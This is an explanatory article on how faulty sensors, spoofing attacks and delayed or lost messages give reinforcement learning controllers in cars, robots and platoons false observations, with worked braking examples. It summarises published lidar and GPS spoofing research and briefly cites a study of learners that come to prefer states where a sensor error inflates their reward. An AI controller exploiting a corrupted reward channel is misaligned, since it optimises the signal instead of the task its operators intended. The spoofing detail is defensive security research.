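# Reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems: what happens when sensors and communication links give the controller false observations

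## What does a reinforcement learning controller observe, and where can that go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers use it, or are testing it, for jobs in which a bad action can injure people or cut off an essential supply, such as driving cars, flying drones, balancing power grids, timing traffic signals, and dosing insulin. In all of these jobs, the program's only information about the world is the numbers that sensors and communication links deliver. Those numbers can be wrong even when the program runs exactly as designed.

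### How training produces a policy

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) explains the basic terms using the example of a car. The state is the set of values that describes the situation, such as the positions of the vehicles and the colour of the traffic light. An action is a move such as accelerating or turning right. The reward is the score given after an action, positive if the car gets closer to its destination and negative if it hits a guardrail. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in a given situation. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many parameters that are adjusted during training.

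Braking early costs time now and avoids a crash later, so maximising the next reward alone would produce a poor driver. Training maximises the return instead, which is the sum of all future rewards, each one shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step of waiting:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If a controller makes ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as a collision now when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and hardly at all when γ is 0.9.

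*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a reward for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. The controller loses a point for a collision or for driving backwards. It also receives a penalty that grows steeply as the car intrudes on the safe distance, and another for driving slower than the lead car when the gap is longer than necessary. The reward doesn't specify how to brake, so the controller learns that through repetition. The penalty for driving slowly also teaches it to close long gaps, so a sensor that overstates the gap can lead it to drive too close to the car in front.

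Controllers crash often during early trial and error, so developers usually train them in simulation. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual training environment as one with full visibility of the system, no delay and no consequences for bad choices, whereas real machines have all the delays and noise that the simulator leaves out. Some policies trained in simulation have nevertheless run on real vehicles. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes car-following policies trained entirely in a simulation that used recorded traffic data. In November 2022, a research team ran learned controllers on 100 vehicles on the I-24 motorway in Nashville, which *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable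 Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

Developers commonly freeze a policy before using it, meaning that its parameters stop changing. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) also train and freeze each policy in their benchmark before disturbing it. A frozen policy no longer learns from rewards, so if a faulty reading leads to a bad action once, the same reading will lead to the same action again.

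### The true state and the observation

The true state is the actual condition of the car and its surroundings, and it determines what happens next. The observation is the list of numbers the policy receives as input. Demontis and colleagues note that the two may or may not coincide, but much of the literature treats them as the same. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use the words interchangeably unless they specify otherwise, because the observed numbers are sufficient for control in their simulated tasks. That is reasonable in a simulator, which can copy its own internal values directly into the policy, but a car has no such values to copy.

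Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a disturbed observation doesn't change the true state, and affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision. For example, a wrong distance reading in a vehicle causes harm only if it makes the policy brake differently than it would have with the correct reading.

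Learned cruise controllers can work with very few inputs. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (2022) describes two designs that use the car's own speed, its acceleration and the distance to the vehicle in front. Suppose that distance is 40 m.

1. A radar sends out a signal and picks up the echo.
2. Signal processing converts the echo into a distance and a closing speed.
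3. Object detection decides whether the echo came from a vehicle, and whether that vehicle is in the same lane.
4. State estimation combines the new value with earlier ones. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next value from a model of the motion and then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement.
5. A data link carries the estimate to the computer that runs the policy, where software rescales it and writes it into a fixed place in the input list.

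The perception pipeline is everything between the world and that list. An error can enter at any stage, such as a badly mounted radar, an echo from the neighbouring lane, a filter that smooths away a real change, a late message, or two swapped entries in the list. Some designs skip the middle stages by feeding camera images straight into the network, but they still depend on the camera and the cable.

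A number that comes out of this chain carries no record of how it was produced, so a 40 from a clean echo looks the same to the controller as a 40 from an old message. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the observation also include each reading's age and a marker for whether the reading is present and valid. This is sensible, but the marker is only as reliable as the component that sets it, and a miscalibrated sensor will normally mark its own output as valid.

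*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) notes that policies trained on the true state tend to perform worse when developers deploy them on noisy observations.

### Causes and forms of perception defects

A perception defect is any fault, environmental degradation or attack in the perception pipeline that makes the observation wrong, late or absent. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) links the causes to three engineering standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but does not work properly in some surroundings, such as a satellite positioning receiver in a tunnel or between tall buildings. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks.

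The line between environmental conditions and instrument faults is less clear than the standards suggest, because weather can cause an instrument fault. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) gives the example of ice or rain clogging the Pitot tube, the probe from which an aircraft derives its airspeed.

Zhao and colleagues also include the case where a healthy sensor reports an abnormal value because something in the vehicle has broken. This is not a perception defect, because the reading is true. For example, the thermometer on an overheating battery correctly shows a very high temperature. Software would create a perception defect if it discarded that reading as an outlier.

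They add that one symptom can have several causes, so the data alone often won't identify the source. An error's effect on the policy depends on its form rather than its source. The table shows the main forms for a lead car that is actually 40 m away, unless otherwise stated.

| Form | What reaches the policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scatter around the true value | 38, 43, 39, 41 m |
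| Constant bias | Every reading is off by the same amount | 60, 60, 60, 60 m |
| Drift | The error grows slowly | 40, 41, 42, 43 m |
| Dropout | No reading, or a blank | Nothing, or 0 m |
| Freeze | The last reading repeats as if it were new | Still 40 m after the gap has shrunk to 25 m |
| Delay | A correct reading of an earlier moment | 45 m, the gap half a second ago |
| Phantom object | An object that does not exist | A second car at 15 m |
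| Missing object | No trace of an object that does exist | An open road |

*Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running and producing wrong data. Even a shutdown can be hard to notice, because software often represents a missing reading as a number. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, simulates dropout by setting entries in the observation to zero. If such an entry is the gap between two cars, zero means that they are touching. Another test in the benchmark shuffles chosen readings over time, which produces implausible combinations of individually plausible values.

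A frozen sensor can go unnoticed because its fixed reading is sometimes correct. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), the position sensor in a simulated robot arm's shoulder always reports −1.5 radians, which is correct whenever the shoulder is at that angle.

*Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) defines bias as a consistent offset and drift as a gradual change, and notes that a bias may be the result of an earlier drift. A sudden bias is easier to detect than a slow drift. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) compared readings from industrial flow meters with forecast values. Loss of precision widened the spread of the differences, and a sudden bias shifted their average immediately. A slow drift didn't change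 the spread, and it moved the average so gradually that it could be mistaken for a real change in the flow. By the same reasoning, a bias present from the moment a sensor is switched on produces no jump for such a method to detect.

According to *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2024), the vast majority of work on faulty observations assumes noise that keeps the observed state within a small distance epsilon of the true one. That assumption doesn't cover complete dropout or an observation that omits a car, so a good result under small noise is weak evidence that a controller can handle either.

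### Changed dynamics, actions and rewards

Chen and colleagues classify disturbances by where they enter the loop between policy and environment, which separates perception defects from three other problems that can look similar from outside.

Changed dynamics means that the same action has a different effect. On ice, for example, braking slows a car less, even if the sensors are accurate. A corrupted action is one that the machine executes differently from how the policy chose it, because an actuator sticks or a safety layer trims the command. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log the executed action and any intervention by the safety layer.

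Corrupted rewards are mainly a problem during training. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that come to prefer situations in which a sensory error inflates the observed reward. New errors of this kind cannot affect a frozen policy because, as Schott and colleagues point out, the reward function only operates during training. A system that keeps learning after deployment would still be exposed to them.

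A delay is a perception defect only when it gives the controller outdated information. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes such delays from those that postpone the control itself.

Sorting disturbances by type is useful because protection against one type does not reliably extend to others. Chen and colleagues found that the type of disturbance a training method claims to address does not fully predict which type it handles best. When they combined several disturbances in two simulated tasks, changed dynamics harmed performance most, so faulty observations are not always the largest danger.

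### A car that reads every gap 20 metres too long

Take a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that comes up behind another at a steady 15 m/s. The true gap is 40 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s. The controller brakes according to a simple rule:

braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

This is the constant deceleration that brings the closing speed to zero just as the gap runs out. It leaves no safety margin, to keep the arithmetic simple. With a correct reading, the controller brakes at 10² ÷ 80 = 1.25 m/s², and the cars reach equal speed just as they touch.

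If the sensor always reads 20 m too much, the controller receives 60 m and brakes at 10² ÷ 120 = 0.83 m/s². The mistake does not become apparent as the cars get closer.

| True gap | Reported gap | Closing speed | Braking applied | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 60 m | 10.0 m/s | 0.83 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
| 20 m | 40 m | 8.2 m/s | 0.83 m/s² | 1.67 m/s² |
| 10 m | 30 m | 7.1 m/s | 0.83 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
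| 5 m | 25 m | 6.5 m/s | 0.83 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |
| 0 m | 20 m | 5.8 m/s | 0.83 m/s² | Impact |

The braking stays constant because the readings are consistent with one another. The reported gap shrinks exactly as fast as the closing speed implies, and the closing speed falls as it should for a car 20 m further away. After about five seconds the cars collide at 5.8 m/s, while the sensor still reports a gap of 20 m.

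Engineers use feedback, which means measuring a result and correcting for it, to compensate for many kinds of fault, but it does not correct a constant error in the feedback signal. Suppose instead that the sensor is accurate and the brakes deliver only two thirds of the commanded deceleration, so the car again starts by slowing at 0.83 m/s². The gap reading now reflects the shortfall, and the rule raises the command. With 5 m to go, the command has doubled to 2.5 m/s² and the closing speed is down to 5 m/s. If the brakes have enough force in reserve, the closing speed keeps falling towards zero as the gap closes.

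For a bias of b metres and a true starting gap of d metres, the impact speed is the initial closing speed times √(b ÷ (d + b)). Because of the square root, the impact speed falls more slowly than the bias. A 2 m bias, a tenth of the original, still produces an impact at 2.2 m/s. A controller that aims to match speeds 25 m behind the lead car would finish 5 m behind it despite the 20 m error. An error that makes the gap look smaller only makes the car brake early.

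The rule in this example is hand-written, and a learned policy might brake quite differently. But if the gap reading is its only source of information about distance, it cannot distinguish a car at 40 m with the bias from a car at 60 m without it.

Filtering does not reliably correct false observations either. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) simulated a conventional cruise control with a Kalman filter while an attacker added small, sustained errors to the car's measurement of its own speed. The gap to the car ahead widened at first, then fell to nearly zero.

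Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested a frozen, learned walking policy on a simulated four-legged robot. Without faults or pushes, the robot walked in all 16 test episodes. With a constant error of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) in its turn-rate sensor, it walked in none of 16. With a constant offset in the position sensor of one rear thigh, it walked in 3 of 16. They counted the robot as walking only if it stayed upright and kept close to the commanded velocity, so in some of these failures it may have wandered off course without falling over.

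## How do sensor faults and attacks become wrong inputs?

A sensor reading starts as a physical signal, such as a radar echo or the light that reaches a camera. The type of signal determines what can go wrong, so fog that ruins a camera image may barely affect a radar.

Self-driving cars and robots mostly rely on cameras, lidar, radar, satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The main physical experiments on these sensors tested the sensor itself, an object detector, conventional driving software or a network trained without reinforcement learning. They still show which false observations a reinforcement learning policy could receive.

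### Cameras

Low sun can saturate part of a camera image, turning it white and hiding whatever is there. Fog reduces contrast, starting with distant objects. Mud on the lens covers the same part of every image until someone cleans the lens, and a broken connection can produce a black frame or repeat the last one. If an object detector sits between the camera and the policy, glare and fog usually cause the policy's input to omit an object. Investigators have examined this kind of failure in crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility.

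An attacker can also change the scene instead of tampering with the camera. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) describes stickers on traffic signs and printed patches that cause neural networks to misclassify objects. The camera records the sticker or patch accurately, and the error arises in object detection, so a check of the camera hardware would find nothing wrong.

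Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also explain that such an error spreads because the detector's output goes straight into planning and control with little human oversight, and later stages can amplify it. Designs that feed images straight into the policy have no intermediate list of objects to inspect.

### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse, timing the echo, and multiplying half the round-trip time by the speed of light. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a timing error of one nanosecond moves the measured point by 15 cm. Thousands of these measurements in different directions form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that an object detector searches for the shapes of cars and people.

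Fog, snow and spray reflect some lidar pulses before they reach an object. This puts points in empty air and weakens the echoes from real objects further away, so bad weather can produce phantom objects and hide real ones. Dirt on the sensor's window can block its view in a whole direction.

Another laser can have similar effects, because the receiver registers any light of the right wavelength that arrives at the right time. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023; presented at NDSS 2024) measured these effects on nine lidar models. The attack laser was at most 10 m from the lidar, and neither device was on a moving vehicle. The tests covered injection, which adds false points to create a phantom object, and removal, which displaces a real object's points until the detector no longer recognises it.

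Most earlier research on injection had used a single lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. The team injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees on that model, while about 2,000 are enough to represent a car just ahead. They could also arrange the false points into the outline of a car or a person. Of the seven models in their table of injection results, only the VLP-16 allowed this control over shape.

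To draw a false shape in a lidar's readings, an attacker must predict when the lidar will fire. Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses. The Hesai XT32 instead uses a technique called fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a particular spacing to help it recognise its own echoes. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also protect against attackers.

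An attacker can remove an object from the lidar's data without predicting anything, by sending a stream of stray pulses that drowns out the real echoes and scatters the object's points to random distances. This displaced thousands of points on five of the seven models, but only 113 on the XT32 and 28 on the Ouster OS1-32. The OS1-32 resisted the attack because it uses an unusual laser wavelength, and the team had no matching laser. In an outdoor test with real cars, an object detector used in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, failed to detect five vehicles in front of the lidar for more than ten seconds.

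Whether a phantom car reaches the policy also depends on the detector's training data. Sato and colleagues simulated injected cars using the timing variation they had measured on five newer lidars, then tested one detector design trained on several datasets. On average, the version trained on Apollo's data classified 10 per cent of the phantom cars as real, and the version trained on the public nuScenes dataset classified all of them as real. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which could help it detect distant or half-hidden cars but also makes phantoms easier to create.

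### Lidar attacks on a moving car

It is harder to aim at a small lidar on a moving car than at one on a laboratory bench. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that automatically tracks a lidar from up to 110 m away. They tested it on a private road, where a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar at six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h, four times at each speed. A pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane, and the team tried to remove the pedestrian from the point cloud.

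The table gives results at 60 km/h for two newer lidars. The Livox Horizon randomises its timing. The Hesai AT128 uses fingerprinting, and the team attacked it with a modified method that requires some knowledge of how the sensor scans. The "missed anyway" columns show how often, as a percentage, the detector failed to find the pedestrian without an attack, calculated from the paper's detection rates.

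| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: missed anyway | Hesai AT128: attack success | Hesai AT128: missed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

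In the Horizon result, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 m when there was no attack. Under attack, it almost never did until the car was within 20 m, which Sato and colleagues give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. At that speed, the car takes three seconds to go from 70 m to 20 m from the pedestrian, and for nearly all of that time a policy relying on this detector would have received an observation without a pedestrian in it. The attack succeeded about as often at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h.

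For the AT128, the 50 per cent success rate between 20 and 30 m is not evidence that the attack worked, because the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack. The attack had a clear effect beyond 40 m. The team attributes the weaker results at close range mainly to its equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's signal and so did not fire.

Injection also worked at 60 km/h on an older lidar, the Velodyne VLP-32c. The device placed a false wall across the road, averaging about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 m away. A human was driving, so the test measured the false points but not how driving software would respond to them.

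The team measured that response at lower speeds, on a small self-driving vehicle that also carried a VLP-32c. The vehicle ran Autoware.ai, a conventional open-source driving system that detected objects by grouping nearby lidar points. It stopped 7 m short of an inflatable dummy car when there was no attack, but drove into the dummy at 5 km/h under the removal attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

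Tests on moving vehicles at up to 60 km/h showed that an attack can falsify the point cloud and the detector's output, but the tests in which software controlled the vehicle took place at 15 km/h or less. Sato and colleagues think an attack could very likely cause a crash at high speed, but their test site did not allow them to try it. The same team's journal article, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), also covers ways to detect the attacks.

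Detecting a removal attack may be easier than recovering from one. Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise the unusual scatter of random points fairly easily. However, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the remaining points as nearly random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene. A car could therefore detect that its lidar is unreliable and still not know whether someone is standing in the road.

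### Radar, satellite navigation and inertial sensors

Radar measures distance by timing radio echoes. It also measures relative speed directly, because motion shifts the echo's frequency. Radio waves pass through fog and dust well, but most car radars produce a coarse picture with little detail about shape. Echoes can bounce off guard rails or tunnel walls and appear as phantom objects. Some systems filter out stationary echoes because bridges and signs produce so many, which can remove a stopped car from the observation. Sato and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers falsified the distance reported by a millimetre-wave radar, the type commonly used in cars. The policy would then receive a wrong gap, as in the cruise-control example with the 20 m bias.

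A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals from several satellites. In a street of tall buildings, a signal may reach the receiver only after bouncing off a wall. The detour makes that satellite appear further away and shifts the calculated position, an error called multipath. In a tunnel, the receiver gets no signal at all. Jamming, which aircraft crews also face, has the same effect. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver keeps reporting a normal-looking position. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, describes spoofing of GPS, the American satellite system, as more mature than other kinds of sensor spoofing.

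Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. In dead reckoning, a computer adds up these readings over time to estimate how far and in which direction a vehicle has moved. Errors in the readings also add up, so a constant acceleration error of b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.05 m/s² puts the position estimate off by 2.5 m after ten seconds and 90 m after a minute. Temperature changes and ageing can cause such errors. The 2022 review also lists spoofing of inertial sensors as a possible attack.

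Inertial sensors are useful for checking other sensors because they need no signal from outside the vehicle, so fog and radio jamming do not affect them. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked SLAM, a method in which a vehicle builds a map from lidar scans and finds its own position by matching each new scan against earlier ones. False points disturbed the matching and shifted the estimated position, even in cities and indoor spaces, where earlier attacks had often failed because there were many real landmarks. Their defence compares the lidar position with one estimated from the inertial sensors, a technique called dead reckoning. They report that it detected the attacks accurately and reduced the resulting drift. Dead reckoning also drifts, so this kind of comparison should work better against sudden shifts than slow ones.

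### When sensor fusion hides an error, and when it passes one on

Sensor fusion combines several readings into one estimate. A standard method gives each reading a weight that depends on its estimated uncertainty. Suppose a car determines its position within the lane from GPS and from lidar. The weight of the GPS reading is:

GPS weight = σ_L² ÷ (σ_L² + σ_G²)

Here σ_L and σ_G are the estimated uncertainties (standard deviations) of the lidar and GPS positions. If σ_L is 0.1 m and σ_G is 1 m, GPS gets a weight of about 1 per cent. A GPS error of 5 m then moves the combined estimate by only 5 cm. The car drives normally, so the faulty receiver can go unnoticed for a long time.

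Now suppose the car reaches a stretch with few landmarks, and the lidar uncertainty rises to 1 m. The GPS weight becomes 50 per cent, and the same 5 m error moves the estimate by 2.5 m, enough to put the car in the next lane. Many systems also discard readings that are far from the current estimate. Once the estimate has moved towards the false position, they may discard the correct lidar reading.

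*Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) showed that GPS spoofing can defeat sensor fusion in the positioning software of highly automated cars, although engineers had widely regarded fusion as a promising defence. Sensor noise and imperfect algorithms create periods when the software's position estimate is uncertain and the software gives more weight to GPS. If the GPS signal is false during such a period, the position error grows exponentially, which the paper calls a take-over effect. An attacker cannot cause these periods or observe them inside the software, but can recognise them while following the car, because a small false GPS offset that previously had no visible effect starts to make the car wander in its lane.

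The controller in such a car responds correctly to the position it receives. If the estimate is 1 m too far to the left, the controller steers the car 1 m to the right, until its input shows the car in the middle of the lane. According to *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), the car can then leave the road or drive on the wrong side of it.

That later paper proposes lane detection as a defence, since the car can use lane markings to check its sideways position without GPS. In 2023, its authors knew of no other attack that had defeated fused positioning in highly automated cars. Nagata and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can also shift a position estimate through the lidar, the sensor that protects against false GPS in the example above.

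Object detection has a similar weakness. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how a false lidar reading can lead to a collision. An object missing from the lidar data goes missing from the fused result only if lidar dominates the fusion. The review lists other conditions for a crash, including that the attack continues with little interruption and that the target is close. Sato and colleagues argue that fusion is still far from sufficient as a defence, because the cars with the most automation rely so heavily on lidar. Their collision with the dummy car is weak evidence for this, because the vehicle in that test used lidar alone to detect objects and a camera might have prevented the crash.

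### Black images and frozen images

Two faults can remove the same information but have different consequences. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a camera that delivers a black image with one that keeps repeating an old image. They tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T, which convert camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Both models learned mainly by imitating the actions in recorded demonstrations, rather than by reinforcement learning.

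Each robot had a scene camera that covered the whole workspace and a wrist camera near the gripper. The team ran 450 simulated episodes per condition and ten trials per condition on a real arm. The real arm ran π0.5 and had to put a block into a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials when there was no fault. The table shows the success rates when the fault was present from the start.

| Fault | Simulation (both models) | Real arm (π0.5) |
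|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 29% and 52% | 9 of 10 |
| Scene camera frozen | 6–9% | 5 of 10 |
| Wrist camera black | 13% and 12% | 0 of 10 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0–4% | 0 of 10 |

The simulation gives the clearer comparison. On the real arm, with only ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 60 to 98 per cent for a black scene camera and 24 to 76 per cent for a frozen one, so the difference could be due to chance. All 20 trials with a wrist-camera fault failed, which is more convincing.

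Timing helps explain why a frozen image is so harmful. A black image can change the arm's direction immediately. A frozen image is almost correct at first, so in the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the commands pointed in nearly the same direction as without a fault. Between steps 50 and 79, when the arm had moved but the image still showed the old scene, the two directions had almost nothing in common.

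Success rates alone leave out much of the danger. In simulation, an arm controlled by π0.5 knocked other objects out of place in 5 per cent of episodes when the wrist camera's image was black and in 43 per cent when it was frozen. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps in 36 per cent of episodes with the frozen image and in none with the black one. But when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, a black image caused more dropped objects than a frozen one in both models.

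The arms also had sensors that measured their own position. On the real arm, these sensors helped a lot when the scene camera failed. A version of π0.5 trained without them failed every trial with a black or frozen scene camera. The sensors could not make up for a failed wrist camera, because they don't measure where the block is.

### Seven attacks on a simulated car

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) compares seven kinds of attack in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The agent was a pretrained NEAT model, a neural network that converts camera images and depth information into driving commands. The paper does not describe how the model was trained, but NEAT agents generally learn by imitating an expert driver in the simulator, so the results do not come from a reinforcement learning policy either.

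| Attack | What it changed | Could it affect driving through the agent's observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | Random black and white pixels over 80% of the image | Yes |
| Depth tampering | Patches of false distance | Yes |
| GPS spoofing | The reported position | Yes |
| Reduced update rate | How often sensor data arrived | In principle |
| Lidar phantoms | Five false clusters of points ahead of the car | No, the agent did not use lidar |
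| Event flooding | False signals in an event camera, which records changes in brightness | No, the agent did not use this camera |
| Steering bias | The steering command | No, it altered the action |

Camera noise had the most visible effect. In one of the study's more than 160 runs, the car wove across lanes but reached its destination. Depth tampering also disturbed its path in that run, but less than camera noise. In another run, the car alternated between accelerating and braking fully, then crashed into a fence. In a third, it hit a traffic light, recovered its route, and crashed again during a later attack even though the defences were on.

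The defences worked best against false GPS positions, which the software detected by comparing them with inertial data. Camera noise was easy to detect but hard to correct. An anomaly detector gave normal images an average score of 0.00 and noisy ones about 0.38, but even after filtering, the car's trajectory drift was 30 to 45 per cent.

Two of the reported results need caution. The paper's summary lists unnecessary braking as an effect of lidar phantoms, although the lidar did not influence the agent's driving decisions. The attack on the update rate limited the sensors to 20 updates per second, but they already delivered only 10, so on those figures the limit should not have changed anything.

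## What do delayed, lost or forged messages do to a policy?

Even when a sensor measures correctly, the policy can receive a false observation, because the reading has to travel over a link to the computer that runs the policy. If the message is late, the reading is out of date. If the message is lost, software usually substitutes an old value. An attacker who can write to the link can send the policy almost any number.

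### Three kinds of link

Messages can be delayed or forged even inside a single machine. Many cars carry sensor readings on a CAN bus, a shared cable on which devices take turns to transmit and the most urgent message goes first. Less urgent readings have to wait when the bus is busy. The original CAN standard gives a receiver no way to check who sent a message, so a compromised device can send readings in another device's name.

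Links between machines are usually wireless. The cars in a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under coordinated control, broadcast their position, speed and acceleration. This lets a car respond to braking that its own radar cannot yet detect. *DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes late and missing messages to fading signals, obstructions and interference.

A machine can also run its policy on a remote computer, for example because its own processor is too small for a large neural network. The observation then travels one way and the action travels back. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), only the total delay matters for choosing an action, so a 50 ms delay to the observation is equivalent to a 50 ms delay to the action. However, the policy can use a timestamp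 to tell how old an observation is, but it has to choose an action before that action's delay can be measured.

### What reaches the policy's input

Suppose a car driving at 25 m/s began to brake at 6 m/s² one second ago. Its true speed is now 19 m/s, and it broadcasts its speed to the car behind ten times a second.

| Problem on the link | What happens | What the following car's policy receives |
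|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Every message takes half a second | 22 m/s, the speed half a second ago |
| Jitter | The delay varies, so messages can overtake one another | 21.4, then 20.2, then 20.8 m/s, as if the car had briefly sped up |
| Packet loss | Messages go missing | Nothing, or the last value received, such as 25 m/s |
| Replay | An attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later | 25 m/s, in the correct format |
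| False data injection | An attacker alters a message or makes one up | Any value, such as 27 m/s |

A common response to packet loss is to keep using the last value received. In *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025), which models platoons without reinforcement learning, a car that misses a message keeps the last desired acceleration it received. The paper warns that a collision may follow if a braking car cannot pass its new value back in time. A repeated value looks the same to a policy whether it comes from a lost message or a frozen sensor.

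### Half a second late, or frozen

Take two cars travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m apart. The lead car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. If the follower brakes equally hard, both cars cover the same distance while braking, so the follower loses only the ground it covers before it starts:

lost gap = speed × delay = 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 m

The cars stop 27.5 m apart. The table extends the calculation to longer delays.

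| Delay before the follower brakes | Gap after both cars stop | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 37.5 m | None |
| 0.5 s | 27.5 m | None |
| 1.0 s | 15 m | None |
| 1.6 s | 0 m | The cars just touch |
| 2.0 s | Collision | 11 m/s |
| 3.0 s | Collision | 18 m/s |
| Readings stay frozen | Collision | 22 m/s |

In the last row, the follower's readings freeze just before the lead car brakes. The policy still receives a gap of 40 m and equal speeds, so it holds its speed. After t seconds of braking at 6 m/s², the gap has shrunk by ½ × 6 × t² metres, so the cars collide after √(80 ÷ 6) ≈ 3.65 seconds, at a closing speed of 6 × 3.65 ≈ 22 m/s.

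Even a policy that follows other cars very well can crash here, because holding speed is the right response to the observation it receives. An outage that ends in time does less damage. At ten messages a second, losing five in a row delays the response by half a second, and losing 16 uses up the whole 40 m. A car with its own working radar would detect the braking without any message, so the example applies to a follower that depends on the link, or whose radar readings have frozen on their way to the policy.

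### Why delay breaks the Markov assumption

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that, apart from chance, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Under this Markov assumption, a policy that sees the current state needs no memory of what came before. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes an observation delay of τ steps as oₜ = sₜ₋τ, so at time t the policy sees the state from τ steps earlier. The next state then also depends on the actions taken since that earlier state, which the observation doesn't include.

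For example, a car receives a half-second-old reading that shows a 40 m gap to the car ahead, which is driving at constant speed, and a closing speed of 10 m/s. If the following car has not braked since the reading, the gap is now 35 m and the closing speed is still 10 m/s. If it has been braking at 6 m/s², the gap is 35.75 m and the closing speed is 7 m/s. The braking rule from the first section's cruise-control example, (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap), gives 1.43 m/s² in the first case and 0.69 m/s² in the second. A policy that sees only the old reading has to choose the same braking in both cases.

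A controller that receives delayed observations may keep braking after it has braked enough, then release the brake for too long once it sees the result. Alves Neto notes that even small delays can make an otherwise stable system unstable. In simulated robot tasks with random delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps, Lee and colleagues found that a standard algorithm that ignored the delays did about as well as a policy acting at random.

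### Adding the last k actions

For a fixed delay of k steps, the repair is to give the policy the missing history. Lee and colleagues define an enlarged state that combines the newest available state with every action taken since:

xₜ = (sₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

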